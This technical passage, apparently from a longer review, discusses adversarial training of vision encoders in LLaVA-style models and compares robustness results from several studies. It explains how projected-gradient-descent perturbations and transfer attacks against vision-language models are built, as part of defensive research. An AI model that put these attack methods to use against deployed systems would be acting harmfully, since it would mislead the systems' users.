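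The rewards would have to change as well. In *NoisyRollout*, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. But Multimodal DecodingTrust, the researchers' own test, counts refusals as errors, so a model that followed this part of the advice could score lower on it.

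## Adversarial training of the vision encoder

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most worsens the model's performance, then trains the model on the altered image, whereas augmentation alters images at random. Its main purpose is to protect models against deliberate tampering. But a model that withstands the worst small changes might also cope better with ordinary noise and blur, and recent studies of vision-language models contain some evidence on this.

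### How a worst-case change differs from noise

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes that makes a particular model fail on a particular image. Researchers usually limit its size to a value such as 4/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4. By comparison, even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 on the same scale.

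Such small changes can do serious harm because they all push the model's output in the same direction. Suppose a model's preference for "four" over "three" apples were a weighted sum of an image's n colour values, with weights of equal size w. Random changes of +ε or −ε would mostly cancel out, shifting the sum by about εw√n. An attacker can choose the signs so that every change pushes the same way, which shifts the sum by εwn, or √n times as much. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, so the attacker's pattern would have nearly 600 times the effect of a random one of the same size. Real models are not simple sums, but the example shows why a weak adversarial perturbation can cause errors even when much stronger random noise is harmless.

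An attack can also push a score lower than blur normally would. Even if blur makes a picture useless, the model can still guess from its language prior. An attacker who knows the official answer can make the model give a different one, even on a yes-or-no question that a blind guess would get right half the time.

These patterns are fragile, however. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that, in one experiment, adding random noise to attacked images raised the scores of a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models. Its scores on clean images hardly changed. The noise apparently broke up the pattern, since it also made CLIP's features for the attacked images more like those for the clean ones (the cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71). The paper doesn't claim that this would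 stop an attacker who fully adapts to the defence.

### Searching for the worst change

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. For an image x, a question q and a correct answer a, it works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero, or a random one within the limit.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the loss, −log p(a | x + δ, q).
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
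4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With step size η and limit ε, each round computes

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(gradient of the loss), −ε, ε)

The training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The whole procedure is a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_θ(a | x + δ, q) ]

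The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value.

Each round of the search requires another pass through the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often takes 5 to 10 times more compute than ordinary training. Developers therefore typically use only two to five rounds per image in training and save searches of 100 rounds or more for testing.

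Even a long search can miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. With perturbations limited to 8/255, one LLaVA model's caption score was 48.6 under a simple attack and 17.9 under a stronger one that used several correct captions to guide the search.

### FARE: keeping the features in place

To avoid the cost of training from scratch, earlier methods modified a finished CLIP encoder. One of the best known is FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the copy in training. FARE minimises

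average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

A copy of CLIP's vision encoder learns to give the worst perturbed version of an image the same features that the original encoder gives the clean image. This training needs no labels or captions. Because its features stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put the copy into an existing LLaVA model without retraining the language model.

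Staying close to the original CLIP also limits how much the encoder can change. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust-LLaVA* that FARE trains for only two passes through ImageNet to preserve CLIP's general abilities, and argue that this short training is why it gains only modest robustness.

### Adversarial training on web images

Later studies used encoders that had been trained for much longer on web images, with perturbed images throughout. Malik and colleagues used two encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which other researchers had trained adversarially on captioned web images and then on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255. They built each encoder into LLaVA and trained the projector and language model on unperturbed images.

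Wang and colleagues trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on about a billion web images. The image width increased from 112 to 336 pixels over three stages, and the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255 in the last stage. They then trained some of their LLaVA models on perturbed images as well, a step they call adversarial visual instruction tuning.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, a June 2026 follow-up to *Robust-LLaVA*, uses AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained adversarially on web data but not trained further on ImageNet. It is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder. The researchers also tried keeping the encoder fixed and adversarially training the projector and language model, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and three search rounds.

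The table gives scores on clean images and under strong attacks with a limit of 8/255. Caption scores are CIDEr multiplied by 100. VQAv2 scores are per cent accuracy on questions about everyday photographs.

| Study | Encoder | COCO captions, clean → attacked | VQAv2, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | CLIP | 126.5 → 2.4 | 75.7 → 0 |
| | FARE | 117.3 → 18.0 | 66.6 → 22.0 |
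| | AdvXL-G | 110.4 → 47.1 | 68.0 → 34.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | CLIP | 121.7 → 2.6 | 71.5 → 0 |
| | FARE | 106.8 → 30.4 | 66.4 → 20.7 |
| | ΔCLIP | 120.1 → 76.4 | 74.8 → 41.1 |
| | ΔCLIP, with adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 → 81.3 | 69.5 → 52.4 |
| *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* | CLIP | 121.3 → 1.6 | 75.5 → 0 |
| | FARE | 108.7 → 17.9 | 67.1 → 19.1 |
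| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 → 53.1 | 72.4 → 37.6 |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 112.8 → 56.2 | 67.6 → 42.8 |

Each attacked score comes from 500 random images, and only rows from the same study are comparable because the studies differ in their samples and training details. These differences probably explain why FARE's caption score under attack is 18 in two studies and 30 in the other.

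In each study, ordinary CLIP loses almost all of its score, FARE keeps a modest part, and the encoders adversarially trained on web data keep about two fifths to three quarters. Adversarial tuning of the whole model adds protection.

Adversarial tuning fails if the encoder is fragile. When the researchers applied it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on four question sets fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Scores under attack stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues had the same result and describe their model as "completely crashed". A likely reason is that an attacker can change a fragile encoder's output almost at will. The visual tokens then have no reliable relation to the correct answer, so the language model learns to rely on them less.

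Results differ on whether to keep the encoder fixed during this step. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, updating it lowered the average caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated theirs at one twentieth of the normal learning rate, and their models became more robust. Slow updates may preserve what the encoder learned in its earlier training.

### The cost on ordinary images

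Wang and colleagues conclude that their approach causes little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Compared with a CLIP encoder that takes images of the same size, ΔCLIP lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.7 points on VQAv2 and 1.0 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. But ΔCLIP is also larger and learned from different pictures with richer captions. These advantages may have hidden a larger loss. A fair test would train the same encoder on the same pictures without perturbations, but the main results of the three studies don't include one.

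The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial tuning is easier to measure, because the encoder and data stay the same. Wang and colleagues' model scored 74.8% on clean VQAv2 images without adversarial tuning, 73.8% when tuned with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and 69.5% with a limit of 8/255. Under attack at 8/255, the scores were 41.1%, 43.9% and 52.4%, respectively. Tuning at 8/255 lowered accuracy by about 5 points on clean images and raised it by about 11 on attacked ones, so it is a poor choice for someone who expects no attacks.

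*Investigating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the same step lowers the average caption score slightly, from 96.1 to 92.1. However, its separate scores for the two caption sets average 88.8 after tuning, so the true drop may be about 7 points instead of 4.

Some encoders lose much more fine detail than others. The next table compares clean scores from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, all from models whose language model was trained in the ordinary way.

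| Encoder | COCO captions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 42.9% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 31.0% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 21.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 42.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 39.0% |

FARE lowered LLaVA's caption score by about a tenth but its accuracy on text by more than a quarter. The most informative comparison is between AdvXLCLIP-H and AdvXL-H, which was trained further on ImageNet. The extra training apparently halved accuracy on text. Naming the main object in a photograph seldom requires reading small letters, so an encoder can lose the ability to read them during ImageNet training without penalty. Adversarial training on varied web pictures doesn't seem to destroy fine detail in the same way.

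The main results of the three studies give no separate scores for counting or colour. The closest measure is LLaVA's combined score on MME, which covers both and was 1,511 with CLIP, 1,442 with ΔCLIP and 1,293 with FARE. FARE also made LLaVA worse at detecting whether an object is present, lowering its F1 score on POPE, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 86 with CLIP to 77. A model that misses objects will probably also miscount them.

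Adversarial training should do little harm to colour naming, because a change of 4 levels can't turn a red apple green. An encoder that learns to ignore such changes can still tell red from green, though it might confuse similar shades. Counting accuracy could fall more if only a faint edge separates two touching apples. Both are guesses that could easily be checked by a test that scores colour and counting separately.

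### Does it help with ordinary corruptions?

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness* also tested LLaVA on 15 types of corruption at five severities. It reports how much of the score at the mildest severity was lost by the strongest:

drop = (score at severity 1 − score at severity 5) ÷ score at severity 1

The table gives these relative drops as percentages for three encoders on COCO captions and VQAv2. A negative drop means the score rose. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

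| Corruption | Captions: CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | VQAv2: CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| Elastic warping | 33.6 | 32.6 | 23.7 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 47.5 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
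| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 13.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 18.3 | 13.9 |

The researchers emphasise that the encoders with adversarial web training did better than FARE, which is true for most corruptions but not for reduced contrast. The comparison with ordinary CLIP is much less favourable, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to use adversarial training at all. AdvXLCLIP-L had a smaller drop than CLIP for only 5 of the 15 corruptions on captions and 7 on VQAv2. On OKVQA, whose questions also require general knowledge, its average drop was 13.2%, compared with 12.5% for CLIP.

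Adversarial training seems to help with some corruptions and hurt with others. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than CLIP on compression, warping and Gaussian noise, but worse on defocus blur, motion blur, fog and especially reduced contrast, which cut its caption score by 95%.

The training objective may explain the problem with contrast. With a limit of 4, an attacker can raise the darker side of an edge by 4 levels and lower the brighter side by 4, which erases any difference of up to 8 levels. To withstand such attacks, a model must learn not to depend on differences that small. ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting keeps only 5% of each pixel's distance from the average, so an edge of 100 levels shrinks to 5. The edge is still in the file, but the model has learned to ignore edges that faint. Fog also reduces contrast, while compression mostly adds small errors that adversarial training teaches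 a model to ignore.

This explanation is easy to test by stretching the contrast of the faded pictures back to normal before giving them to the model. Rounding would have destroyed some detail, but if most of the lost score returned, faint edges would be the main cause.

The drops are measured from the mildest corruption instead of the clean image. This is a serious weakness, because an encoder that has already failed at severity 1 can show only a small drop by severity 5. If a model's caption score were 120 on clean images, 60 at severity 1 and 45 at severity 5, the published drop would be 25%, although the model had lost 62.5% of its clean score. The problem matters particularly for glass blur, whose mild version was among the most harmful mild distortions in *VLM-RobustBench*.

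The caption figures for CLIP and FARE are also identical to those in *Robust-LLaVA*, so the two papers provide a single measurement. The older models used a different training recipe from the ones in the newer paper's main results. If the AdvXLCLIP-L figures come from the newer recipe, that could explain part of the difference between columns. It is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for contrast, but small gaps in either direction mean little.

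Wang and colleagues also tested how well encoders classify images in different styles. On the paintings and other depictions in ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 87.8%, its FARE version 80.2% and ΔCLIP 91.3%. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the scores were 59.6%, 56.7% and 68.3%. FARE's losses are to be expected after extra training on ImageNet's photographs. ΔCLIP was a larger model and learned from a different collection of web pictures, which probably included many drawings, so its gains don't show that training on perturbed images helps with drawings.

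### Attacked images in Multimodal DecodingTrust

Multimodal DecodingTrust also has an adversarial test of 1,948 images, covering object recognition (1,064), attribute recognition (607) and spatial reasoning (277). It has no counting tasks. Xu and colleagues perturbed photographs so that surrogate models would encode them like chosen target images. They kept the images that fooled the surrogates and tested other models on them.

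The table gives accuracy on the attacked images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.89% to 90.04%, while LLaVA's fell much further, from the high eighties to 70.02%.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Spatial reasoning | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.74% | 93.08% | 53.79% | 90.04% |
| LLaVA | 66.82% | 94.40% | 28.88% | 70.02% |

LLaVA answered attribute questions slightly better than GPT-4o even under attack. Since no score can start above 100%, the attack lowered LLaVA's score on these questions by at most 5.6 points. All ten tested models scored above 90% on them, so each lost less than 10 points. This is weak support for the benchmark's claim that attribute recognition is especially vulnerable, at least for this kind of change. The attacks may have been better at changing the apparent object than its colour or material.

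The overall scores also depend on how the tasks are weighted. For most models, the overall score is accuracy over all images, more than half of which test object recognition. But the published scores of about 79% for Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro are simple averages of the three tasks. Their accuracy over all images would be 87.9% and 87.2%, which would move them up to second and third place behind GPT-4o.

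GPT-4o's small drop doesn't show that it would resist an attack designed for it, because an attack made for one encoder often has no effect on another. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, images perturbed to fool LLaVA with CLIP lowered that model's caption score to 3.0, but LLaVA with FARE scored 117.4 on the same images, close to its clean score. LLaVA may therefore have dropped more than GPT-4o in Multimodal DecodingTrust because its CLIP encoder is more similar to the surrogates' encoders. Selecting the images that fooled the surrogates would widen the gap between the two models.

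Xu and colleagues advise developers to mix adversarial data into training, but the training studies support this only for certain stages. Perturbed images helped when they were included in the encoder's long training on web pictures, and helped somewhat more when the language model later trained on them too. Adding them only at the later stage, with an ordinary CLIP encoder, ruined the model. Fixed images like those in the benchmark would also be a poor substitute for searching for new perturbations at every training step, because a model can learn to handle one set of perturbations and still be vulnerable to others.

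The advice is harder to justify for a developer whose users send blurred or faded photographs. The available results suggest little average benefit on such images and a real risk when contrast is low. Training on the expected distortions takes less compute and, judging by the driving experiment with blurred and darkened images, works better.
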